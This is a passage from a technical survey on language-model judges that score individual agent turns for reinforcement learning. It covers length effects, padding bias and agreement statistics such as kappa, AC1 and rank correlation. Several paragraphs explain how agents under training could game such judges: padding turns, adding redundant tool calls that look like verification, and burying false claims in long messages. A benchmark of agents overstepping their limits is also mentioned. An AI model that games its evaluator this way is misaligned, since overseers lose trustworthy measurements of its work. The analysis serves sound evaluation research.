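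On Who&When, length also varies with the kind of agent. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Magentic-One's runs average 52 turns, far more than any of the generated teams' runs. Comparing short and long logs therefore largely means comparing two systems whose agents differ and work together differently. Zhang and colleagues' five groups avoid this problem because they contain only Magentic-One logs, but each group has only about a dozen.

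In AgentHallu, differences in error type may also explain some of the apparent effect of length. Five commercial models found the responsible step in 54.9% of reasoning errors but only 11.6% of tool-use errors. If tool-use errors are more common in long runs, they would lower accuracy there even if length itself had no effect. Liu, Yang and colleagues do not separate the effects of length and error type.

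A cleaner test would vary only the length, with the same task and error. Xu and Gao came close when they added plausible reasoning after a planted error without changing the number of steps. Two judges' accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points. So extra text alone can lower accuracy, though the loss here was much smaller than the accuracy gaps between short and long runs in the benchmarks.

### How much the judge reads at once

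In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two complete trajectories was better. Accuracy was stable below about 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where some judges were right less than half the time. The chance of guessing correctly is one half at any length, so it cannot explain the decline. Accuracy fell most for judges that read both trajectories in one prompt. The comparisons test whether judges can tell which attempt is better overall, not which turn went wrong, and longer pairs may also involve harder tasks.

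The effect is less clear on shorter logs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) grouped Who&When's logs by token count and gave Qwen-7B each log in a single prompt. Accuracy varied without a clear trend on the generated teams' logs, but only 31 of those exceed 2,000 tokens. Finding the exact step became especially difficult on Magentic-One's very long logs.

If long prompts are the problem, revealing the run one step at a time should help. Liu, Yang and colleagues tried this with three judges.

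| Judge | Accuracy, whole run | Accuracy, step by step | Tokens, whole run | Tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 42.7% | 7,426 | 25,454 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19.0% | 35.9% | 6,494 | 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 31.2% | 5,017 | 15,630 |
| Average | 24.3% | 36.6% | 6,312 | 17,514 |

Step-by-step reading raised accuracy by 12 points on average. It also nearly tripled token use, because the judge rereads the early steps on every call. Absolute accuracy is low partly because the benchmark leaves out runs on which these three models and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed.

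Shorter prompts may not explain the whole gain. A judge that reads step by step can flag an error at every step, and the accuracy figures cover only runs that contain an error, so a judge that flags more readily can score higher. Judges that read step by step did not get better at separating wrong runs from correct ones. GPT-5's F1 score on that task fell slightly, from 70.2 to 68.5, and the other two judges' scores changed by a point or less.

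Judges may also struggle partly because they have to give the step's number. A judge that reads the whole log has to count steps or copy the right number, whereas in step-by-step reading the program keeps track of the current step. On Who&When, all three models that Deng and colleagues used were 7.6 to 9.3 points more accurate at finding the exact step when reading step by step. But when an answer one step away also counted, reading the whole log was better by 4 to 5 points. The method that JEV's users chose, one question per step, avoids this problem because the judge never has to name a step.

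Step-by-step reading stops at the first step it flags, so each additional good step in a long run is another chance to stop too early. This may be why its accuracy fell more with length than that of the other methods Zhang and colleagues tested. On the Magentic-One logs, it came within five steps of the labeled step in 33.6% of cases, compared with 43.1% for a single prompt. A rough estimate, which assumes the logs are spread evenly over the five length groups, puts random guessing at about a third, so even the single prompt was not far above chance on this measure.

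A judge that reads only up to the current step also misses what happened next, which is why JEV scored the premature placement of the cold mug higher from the prefix than from the whole run. A shorter prompt helps only if it keeps the evidence the judge needs, as Mohammadi's refund-desk test showed.

To keep both local detail and later events, DeFA splits a long run into segments and shows the judge one segment in full, with summaries of all the others. When Deng and colleagues treated each run as one segment instead, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. The share of runs in which the labelled step was among the candidates for the final decision also fell, from 83.2% to 75.0%.

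Choosing a few candidate steps first can also help, if the right step is among them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) checks each step against compressed versions of the run and keeps only those that seem to conflict with something. This filter discarded the labelled step in 58% of runs. In the other 42.0%, the method found the labelled step 45.5% of the time, compared with 29.6% for a single prompt on the same runs. Such a filter is less useful for turn scoring, because the trainer needs a score for every turn.

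### Longer turns and padding

A judge may also prefer a turn simply because it is longer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested this with ordinary written answers. It added repeated sentences to the end of a good answer, then asked the judge to choose between the original and the longer copy, presenting them in both orders. The copy is worse and contains nothing new, so choosing it suggests a preference for length.

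The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, chose the padded copy in 7.5% of comparisons in English (3 of 40), 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili (7 of 40 each), and 25% in Hindi (10 of 40). KC made the 40 comparisons per language from ten answers, two amounts of padding and two orders. Padding sometimes fools a small judge, but it usually does not, and the sample is too small to rank the languages with confidence.

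When a judge scores each turn, even a modest preference for length can affect training. Suppose the opening search for the opera house architect scores 0.8, as before, but scores 0.9 if the agent first writes a long paragraph restating the question and announcing its plan. The search query, its results and the other turns' scores stay the same. The added paragraph raises the turn's advantage from −0.85 to −0.80 with a centred score and a weight of 0.5, and from +0.2 to +0.6 with a standardised score and a weight of 1. The advantage applies to the whole turn, so when it is positive, as in the second case, training also makes the unnecessary paragraph more likely.

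Even if a judge prefers the plain version in most comparisons, and so discourages padding on average, training can still spread a kind of padding that fools it, because the agent tries many wordings and training strengthens those that score well. Repeated sentences are also easy to spot. KC's test does not include padding that looks more like useful work, such as a confident summary of earlier results or a promise to check everything carefully.

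An agent can also add whole turns. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that judges tended to see agents that used more tools as more helpful, although redundant calls were among the most common faults in the rejected trajectories for planning tasks. In the opera house search, a judge with this bias might give the repeated lookup in turn 4 a good score because it looks like verification. If that score were above the group's average, the judge's term would be positive and would reward the agent for a turn that added nothing.

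BabelJudge also defines a test for this, which appends repeated steps to a correct trajectory and counts how often the judge prefers the longer version, but KC reports no results from it. Wang, Hu and colleagues accounted for length when they built their pairs, and included wrong trajectories that closely resemble the right ones in style, so that a judge could not score well just by favouring the longer or the shorter trajectory. Their benchmark is a fairer test of judgement as a result, but it does not measure how much credit a judge would give to padding alone.

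Fan, Chen and colleagues found that judges on AgentProcessBench overlooked wrong facts and broken rules especially when these were small or buried in long text. An agent could therefore gain from a wordy turn even if the judge did not favor length, because a false claim in the middle of a long message is less likely to lower the turn's score.

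## How is agreement between judges measured with kappa and rank correlation?

Kappa measures how often two judges give turns the same label, corrected for chance agreement. Rank correlation measures how similarly they order the turns. Kappa falls when nearly all turns are good, even if the judges are as accurate as before. A rank correlation computed on turns pooled from many trajectories can be high even if the judges rank the turns within each trajectory in opposite orders. The formulas are the same whether the second rater is another judge or a person.

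### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two judges label the same 100 turns.

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| A rejects | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

They agree on 88 turns, but two judges who approve almost everything will agree often whatever they read. If each approved 91% of turns at random, both would approve 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% and both would reject 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8%, so the agreement expected by chance is 83.6%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with this expected agreement, p_e:

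κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.21–0.40 is "fair" and 0.61–0.80 is "substantial", though *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these limits were arbitrary.

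The table is more useful than the label "fair". Of the 15 turns that at least one judge rejected, both rejected only 3. If a trainer penalises rejected turns, replacing judge A with judge B would remove six of the nine penalties and add six on other turns.

### Why kappa falls when bad turns are rare

Suppose each judge labels 90% of good turns and 90% of bad turns correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on 82% of turns, whatever share of the turns is bad. But kappa is 0.64 if half of the turns are bad, 0.39 if a tenth are, and 0.25 if a twentieth are. Bad turns are much rarer in successful runs than in failed ones, so kappas from the two kinds of run are not comparable.

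Kappa can drop to zero or below when faults are very rare, even if the judges agree on almost every case. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for File Read violations, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds that rarely occurred. If a judge flags two of 100 actions and a person flags two others, they agree on 96% of actions, but kappa is −0.02.

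Gwet's AC1, a common alternative, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, p_e = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of approvals. In the example above, p_e is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.164, so AC1 is 0.86, while kappa is 0.27. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one label covers more than 60% of cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), whose validation sets are skewed by design, reports AC1, raw agreement and PABAK instead of kappa. For two labels, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, which is 0.76 in the example.

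For turn scores, AC1 can hide a judge's failure to find bad turns. If judge B is replaced with one that approves every turn without reading it, agreement with A rises from 88% to 91% and AC1 rises from 0.86 to 0.90, while kappa falls to 0. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* similarly found that AC1 stays close to raw agreement when two raters agree on only one of the two labels. AC1 values also can't be interpreted on Landis and Koch's scale, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns.

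Reporting several agreement figures is safer than reporting one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside two chance-corrected measures, so that readers can tell real disagreement from the effect of skewed labels. For turn scores, reporting how many turns both judges reject and how many only one rejects would settle most doubts.

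### Ordered scores and larger panels

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. With AgentProcessBench's labels, though, confusing a neutral step (0) with a correct one (+1) is a smaller mistake than confusing a harmful step (−1) with a correct one. *Weighted kappa* takes the size of the disagreement into account:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance between the two labels, so it is 1 for labels one step apart and 4 for labels two steps apart. Suppose two judges label 100 turns. Both give +1 to 60 turns, 0 to 10 and −1 to 10. They disagree on the other 20, and each judge gives the higher label in half of those.

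| The 20 disagreements | Agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All between 0 and +1 | 80% | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| All between −1 and +1 | 80% | 0.57 | 0.38 |

In the second case, the judges' scores would give the agent opposite training signals on a fifth of its turns, and only weighted kappa shows this disagreement.

Some studies report weighted kappa and AC1 together. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, each scored 4,134 chatbot replies from 0 to 3 for how far reassurance had crowded out useful advice. Their weighted kappa was 0.756. When they reduced the scores to a yes/no label, AC1 was 0.896. The AC1 figure may be higher because the labels changed, because AC1 corrects for chance differently, or both.

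*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more judges. For each turn, it takes the share of pairs of judges that agree, so a two-to-one vote counts as one agreeing pair out of three. It averages these shares over all turns and corrects the average for chance agreement with the usual formula. The expected agreement is the sum of p_k² over the labels, where p_k is the share of all ratings with label k.

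*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same turn, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings picked from anywhere in the data. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, for example same or different for labels and squared distance for numerical scores. Alpha works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, which is useful when a judge sometimes returns no valid score.

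A single value for a panel can hide which judges disagree. Ariel and Laban found an alpha of 0.65 on the same scale across six raters (four people and two language models). But two of the people, who had not helped write the scoring rules, had a weighted kappa of 0.79 with each other, while their average score had a weighted kappa of only 0.49 with the models' average. *OmniaBench* (2026) deals with this by reporting the lowest correlation between any two judges as well as the mean.

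### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Many judges return numbers instead of labels, and exact matches between numbers are rare. Rank correlation compares only the order. Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank and, if there are no ties, equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of turns and d is the difference between a turn's two ranks. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of turns instead:

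τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

C is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the judges put 80% of pairs in the same order and 20% in opposite orders.

A constant difference in leniency between judges doesn't affect rank correlation, but it can lower kappa. In the failed search for the architect of the Sydney Opera House, one judge scored the five turns 0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. A judge who always gives 0.2 more would score them 1.0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The order is the same, so the rank correlation (rho) is 1. But if a score above 0.5 counts as approval, the first judge approves only the opening search, and the second also approves the lookup of Hall's date of birth, so kappa on those approvals is 0.55.

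The effect of the extra 0.2 depends on the training recipe. In the additive scheme of Fan's and Liu's teams, the trainer subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the extra 0.2 completely, so it is appropriate there to use rank correlation, which the 0.2 doesn't affect. With raw scores or a fixed threshold, the difference would affect the agent's training signal.

Rank correlation also ignores the distances between scores, which do affect the agent. If one judge scores three turns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and another scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their rho is 1. After each judge's mean is subtracted, the third turn gets +0.1 from the first judge and +0.5 from the second. Pearson's correlation (r) uses the scores themselves, so it reflects part of this difference. Like rank correlation, it ignores constant leniency.

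### What ties do

Suppose a third judge gives the opening search a 1 and the other four turns a 0. Compared with the first judge's scores, four of the ten pairs are in the same order, none are reversed and six are tied in at least one judge's scores. The result depends on how the formula treats ties:

| Treatment of ties | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out tied pairs (Goodman and Kruskal's gamma) | 4 / 4 = 1.00 |
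| Adjust for each judge's ties (tau-b) | 4 / √(9 × 4) = 0.67 |
| Keep all ten pairs in the denominator (tau-a) | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |

The third judge gave the click on Hall the same score as the later turns, so the first result greatly overstates the agreement. A study should state which version of rank correlation it uses and how many pairs are tied.

The opposite problem arises when a tie is correct. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on evaluating machine translation, gives an example in which one metric gets 1 of 15 pairs wrong and another gets 6 wrong. The usual versions of tau rate the first metric about the same as the second or even lower, because they give no credit for correctly predicting a tie. Two turns can also deserve the same score, such as two equally useless searches. We can avoid this problem by measuring the share of pairs a judge gets right and counting correctly predicted ties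 as right.

### Why pooling trajectories misleads

Researchers often put all turns from all trajectories into one list and calculate a single correlation. Suppose two judges score two trajectories of three turns each:

| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Judge B | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 8, 7 |

In the pooled list, A's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and B's are 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 16, so

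ρ = 1 − 6 × 16 / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.54

Yet within each trajectory, rho is −1. The judges agree that the second trajectory is better, but they rank the turns within each trajectory in opposite orders. With ten trajectories that continue the same pattern, the pooled rho rises to 0.98, because nearly all pairs now compare turns from different trajectories.

This matters because training compares scores only within a group of attempts at the same task, so differences between tasks disappear. Differences between attempts remain, but the outcome reward often supplies the same information. The judge adds information mainly by distinguishing the turns within an attempt, where A and B contradict each other.

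A simple remedy is to subtract each trajectory's mean from its scores before pooling them. In both trajectories, A's scores then become −1, 0, 1 and B's become 1, 0, −1, which gives the correct correlation of −1. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a standard method for this kind of data, originally for repeated measurements of the same people. It estimates one association shared by all individuals, which in this case are trajectories.

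A study can also calculate a correlation for each trajectory and average the results, but short trajectories make this noisy. With three turns and no ties, rho can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes the same trade-off in machine translation, where pooled correlations compare translations of different texts and per-text correlations depend on very few scores. The coefficient is also undefined if a judge gives every turn in a trajectory the same score. *Ties Matter* grouped a metric's scores into a few coarse levels, and the average correlation rose considerably, partly because texts with undefined correlations dropped out of the average. A judge that often gives every turn the same score could get a higher average in the same way, so a study should report how many trajectories it left out.

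*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) uses a third method to keep problem difficulty from distorting a correlation. It sorts the results for each problem by one measure, averages both measures over all problems at each rank, and correlates the averages. Averaging removes noise, which can bring out a consistent trend, but it also means the correlation can be high when the relationship within individual problems is weak.

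Pooled correlations did give the most consistent rankings when *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) repeatedly split data sets in half and checked whether both halves ranked a set of text-evaluation metrics the same way. For turn scores, however, a consistent ranking helps little if it rests mostly on differences between tasks, which training removes.

Even a correlation within trajectories can overstate agreement. On WebShop, two judges might both score searches high and purchases low, so their scores would correlate even if they disagreed about which purchases were good. Comparing purchases only with other purchases, as Fan and colleagues did in training, avoids this.

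### Good scores and bad choices

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the cost of relying on a pooled correlation. GPT-5 scored four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg checked whether the highest-scoring reply was the best one according to stored reference scores. *Recovery* is the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

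recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the replies chosen that way. The pooled correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. The judge picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice, and its recovery was 21%.

Most of the variation was between prompts, 74% of it for the judge and 81% for the reference. From these figures, we can split the pooled correlation into its two parts:

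0.47 ≈ 0.77 × r(between prompts) + 0.22 × r(within prompts)

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second part contributes only about 0.06. If the judge had ordered the replies to each prompt at random, the pooled correlation would still have been about 0.41.

The pattern was similar for five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within prompts | Recovery |
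|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The strongest judge did well on every measure, so a high pooled correlation is not a bad sign. But the pooled correlation was always higher than the within-prompt correlation, and it could rise without the judges making better choices. When Landesberg recalibrated the judges' scores without changing their order, the pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

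Easy cases also inflated the results. Adding a deliberately unhelpful reply to each set raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the similar replies. A test of turn scores that includes many obvious blunders could overstate a judge's ability just as much.

Ties were another cause. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two replies to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test on pairs, asking the judge directly which reply was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed token budget, comparing all pairs did worse than scoring each reply.

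Landesberg studied choices among finished replies, not training. The closest equivalent in an agent's run is a choice among several actions from the same state, and that comparison also defines credit. The turns of one trajectory start from different states, so even a high correlation within trajectories is only indirect evidence that a judge would recognise the better action at a given point.

### Twenty-one judges, three benchmarks

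*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with reference labels on three benchmarks of chatbot replies. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, most judges matched the label exactly 80% to 85% of the time. The paper reports a corresponding kappa of about 0.48, which is moderate, and a range of 0.38 to 0.51 in its full results.

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. MT-Bench has three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. If chance agreement is one third, as the paper estimates, an exact match of 0.85 would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78. The exact-match figure leaves out replies that people considered tied. If kappa includes them, a kappa of 0.48 would mean that judges agreed with people on only about 65% of all comparisons, probably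 because they rarely recognised a tie. On RewardBench, which has only two labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.956 would give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

RewardBench's labels are also extremely skewed, because its standard loader always puts the better reply first and the correct label is always "A". Observed and expected agreement are then equal, so kappa is 0 for every judge, even one that is right 95% of the time. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order of the replies.

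Judges' rankings by kappa changed a lot between benchmarks, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of these changes mean little, because the kappas of neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average. But Llama's kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, a gap that its MT-Bench rank did not predict. A judge's ranking on chatbot replies is therefore weak evidence of how well it will score an agent's turns.

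A judge that agrees with itself isn't necessarily accurate either, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.99 when it judged the same MT-Bench pairs repeatedly, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29, and it had the strongest preference for a reply's position of all 21 judges. The study switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so its results may not hold for judges that think before they answer.

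### A test in two steps

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) combines correlation and kappa. Three experts and 54 language models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving 0 for wrong, 0.5 for partly right and 1 for right. The first step required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 between a model's scores and the experts' average, and 36 models passed.

The second step compares the model's average kappa with the three experts to the experts' kappas with one another:

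z = (κ of the model − mean κ between experts) / (standard deviation of κ between experts)

A model passes if its z is above −1. Of the 36 models, 27 passed, and four of those agreed with the experts unusually well, with a z above 1. Han and colleagues leave open whether these four are more reliable than a single expert or miss subtleties on which experts reasonably differ.

The paper illustrates the need for the second step with an imaginary judge that scores every answer 0.3 too low. Its correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45 and its z is −15.2. Rejecting this judge is sensible if its scores are used to report the share of right answers. It could still be excellent for scoring turns when the group's mean is subtracted, because the constant 0.3 error cancels out.

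The exact pass mark should also be treated with caution, because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts and the baseline changes slightly with each model. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, while Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753. Both steps also pool answers to different questions, so a model could pass while ranking competing answers to the same question badly.

### Choosing a statistic

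The right statistic depends on what the trainer does with the scores.

| Use of the turn scores | What the judges need to agree on | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise rejected turns | Which turns are bad | Kappa, with the number of turns both reject and only one rejects |
| Reward labels of −1, 0 and +1 | The label, or at least a nearby one | Weighted kappa, or alpha for ordered labels |
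| Use raw scores or a fixed threshold | The scores themselves | Absolute-agreement ICC, mean absolute difference |
| Add centred scores to the advantage | Differences between turns in an attempt | Pearson's correlation after subtracting each trajectory's mean, with the share of ties |
| Average the scores into one reward per attempt | Differences between attempts at a task | Correlation of the attempts' averages within each task |
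| Choose one of several possible actions | The best action | Agreement on the top choice, recovery |
| Compare whole agents | Each agent's average | Correlation of the averages |

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the turns rather than between the judges. The absolute-agreement version counts a constant difference in leniency as disagreement, so a low ICC alongside a high rank correlation often means that one judge is consistently harsher. Song and colleagues used kappa for a yes/no safety label, and Spearman's rho and the mean absolute difference for scores.

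*SeekJudge* (2026) averages its judge's scores. The judge scores every step of an agent's work on a computer, but only the mean enters the reward, and all steps of an attempt share one advantage. Judges A and B from the pooling example would both give the two trajectories means of 2 and 8, so their disagreement about individual turns wouldn't change the reward.

*EgoForge* (2026), which presents a system for generating first-person video, measures agreement on the best candidate. Three judges gave their highest score to the same one of six videos for 81.4% of prompts, compared with about 3% if each had chosen at random. Averages are enough for comparing agents. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judges' scores correlated at 0.95 or higher once averaged for each configuration of the agent. Such a correlation supports ranking agents on a leaderboard, but the averages contain no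 information about single turns.

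## How much do the scores depend on which model judges?

Changing the judge usually has little effect on the ranking of whole agents, but it can change many verdicts on individual turns. In studies that gave the same behaviour to two or three judges, kappa for individual verdicts ranged from 0.35 to 0.87, depending largely on what the judges had to decide. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because judges can make the same mistakes.

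### The same behaviour, different judges

Song and colleagues trained an agent to talk to a simulated dementia patient. During training, Qwen3.5-397B scored each whole dialogue for progress on the care task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's state at the end. It also flagged unsafe dialogues. The team later had both Qwen and DeepSeek-V3.2 judge 2,000 dialogues using identical prompts. The two judges' total scores correlated at 0.91 (Spearman's rho). They disagreed on only 47 safety flags, mostly about whether a firm redirection amounted to coercion.

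Proactivity-Gym, the testbed in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, simulates a user over seven to ten days and tests whether an assistant offers useful help without being asked. Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash scored the same 2,070 runs on the quality of the work and on how much the user would trust the assistant. They also judged whether the assistant handled an urgent task immediately and postponed a competing one.

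*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to turn scoring. It tested whether chatbots act on needs that users only imply. GPT-5.4 wrote a criterion before each tested reply and then labelled the reply pass, partial or fail. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 relabelled replies from seven models in 50 of the dialogues.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao et al., 2026) tested whether models keep track of long conversations in Chinese. For most tasks, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro checked each reply against a list of requirements, one at a time. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (Zhong, Xie et al., 2026) compared three older judges, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 explanations of a murder and 100 samples of role-play.

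| Study | What the judges decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Whether a dialogue was unsafe | κ = 0.87 |
| Song and colleagues | Total score of a dialogue | ρ = 0.91 |
| Ye and colleagues | Whether a reply met one requirement | Fleiss' κ = 0.835 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Quality of an explanation of the murder | κ = 0.58, r = 0.79–0.87 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Quality of role-play | κ = 0.47, r = 0.64–0.72 |
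| *Foundations of Proactive Agents* | Quality of work and trust over a run | ρ = 0.86–0.92 |
| *Foundations of Proactive Agents* | Whether the timing of tasks was right | κ = 0.44–0.49 |
| Harfi and colleagues | Whether one reply met an implied need | κ = 0.35–0.46 |

### Why the figures differ so much

The choice of statistic explains part of the spread in agreement. The murder-mystery judges' scores for explanations correlate at around 0.8, but their kappa is only 0.58, partly because plain kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement. Kappa also compares categories, so Zhong's team must have either grouped its 10-point and 100-point scores or required exact matches, and the kappa value depends on which method they used.

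The rubric probably matters more than the choice of judge. In one Hy-MultiTurn task, the user mentions owning a cat and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flower recommendations. A judge only has to check whether the reply avoids lilies and other flowers toxic to cats. Ye's team fixed the right answers in advance, added notes on acceptable wording and discarded tasks with ambiguous answers. Pairs of judges agreed on 94.1% of decisions on average, so the three judges split on about 9% of the items.

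ProactBench leaves more to interpretation. In one dialogue, the user asked what belongs in a design package and said that the coordinator was away that week. GPT-5.5 mentioned the unresolved coordination notes but mostly returned the requested checklist. GPT-5.4 labelled this reply "partial", though a stricter reader might choose "fail". People also found such cases difficult. On 45 replies with at least three human ratings, the majority matched GPT-5.4's label 29 times, though only three of the 16 mismatches were between pass and fail.

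The same pattern appears within studies. Zhong's judges agreed more on explanations, which they could compare with a reference answer, than on role-play, which had none. Song's judges had a rho of 0.91 for the patient's final state but 0.78 for how natural the caregiver sounded. A question such as "did this step make progress?" is closer to ProactBench's criteria than to a checklist, unless the agent has a written procedure to follow, as in Mohammadi's refund-desk study.

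Agreement also falls when the options are similar. Song's team asked people to compare the trained agent's replies with those of other models. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 when the other model was the small untrained Qwen3.5-9B, but 0.43 when it was GPT-5.4. Language-model judges probably find close comparisons harder too. Such comparisons are normal in GRPO because every attempt in a group comes from the same agent working on the same task.

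A smaller judge from the same family can also give quite different verdicts, as the GPT-5.6 models did when judging progress on OSWorld-Pro.

### What averaging hides

In Proactivity-Gym, the judges' agreement on the complete timing decision had a kappa of 0.44 on individual runs. Their results correlated at 0.95 when averaged over the 90 runs of each combination of model and software. Their rankings by quality of work were almost identical, with a rho of 0.999, but the quality score includes rule-based checks that don't depend on the judge, so some of that agreement was guaranteed.

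Ye's judges also ranked the models almost identically, with a rho of at least 0.98 for every pair of judges. ProactBench's rankings were less stable, with rho between pairs of judges ranging from 0.64 to 0.89 for overall performance. With only seven models, a rho of 0.64 would not pass the usual 5% significance test. Harfi and colleagues conclude that changing the judge preserves the rankings. Their results support this well for replies after the user has said the task is finished, where GPT-5.5 stayed first under all three judges, but less well for the full order of the models.

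An agent may learn different behavior from different judges even when the rankings are stable. If one judge consistently gives repeated searches high scores and the other doesn't, training on the first judge's scores would encourage repeated searches more, even if both judges give the agent the same average score.

### Leniency and order

Subtracting the group's mean removes a constant difference in leniency, but it can't reconcile judges that prefer different turns.

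In Proactivity-Gym, Gemini judged the correctness and grounding of the agents' work more leniently than Qwen did, with scores averaging 0.17 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean absolute difference was also 0.17, so Gemini scored practically every run at least as high as Qwen did. Subtracting each judge's mean would remove the average gap, but not the variation in the gap from run to run.

For trust, scored from 1 to 5, the judges' average scores differed by only 0.13, but their individual scores differed by 0.32 on average. Each judge often gave the higher score, so correcting for average leniency would remove much less of the disagreement here.

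With yes/no labels, subtracting the mean does not fully remove the difference between two judges, even when one is simply more lenient. Qwen decided that the agent had handled the urgent task correctly in 31.3% of runs, and Gemini in 57.4%. They disagreed on 26.7% of runs. These figures imply that Gemini alone approved about 26.4% of runs and Qwen alone about 0.3%, so almost all the disagreement came from Gemini being more lenient.

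Suppose two judges with a similar difference label ten turns. The strict judge approves three, and the lenient judge approves the same three plus three more. After subtracting each judge's mean, the scores are:

| Turns | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three that both approve | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Three that only the lenient judge approves | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Four that both reject | −0.3 | −0.6 |

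The judges never rank two turns in opposite orders, but their scores push the agent in opposite directions on three of the ten turns. Scores with more levels, such as JEV's probabilities, reduce this problem because they can place those three turns between the others.

T²-GRPO, the method from Song's team, goes further and replaces each score with its rank in the group, scaled from −1 for the lowest score to +1 for the highest. Tied attempts get the average of their positions. If one judge is more lenient than another but both produce the same order and ties, the rank scores are identical. Ranking can also magnify a small disagreement. For example, the patient's final state is scored from 0 to 4. If one judge gives all ten attempts a 4, every attempt gets a rank score of 0. If another judge gives one of them a 3, that attempt gets −1 and the other nine get +0.11.

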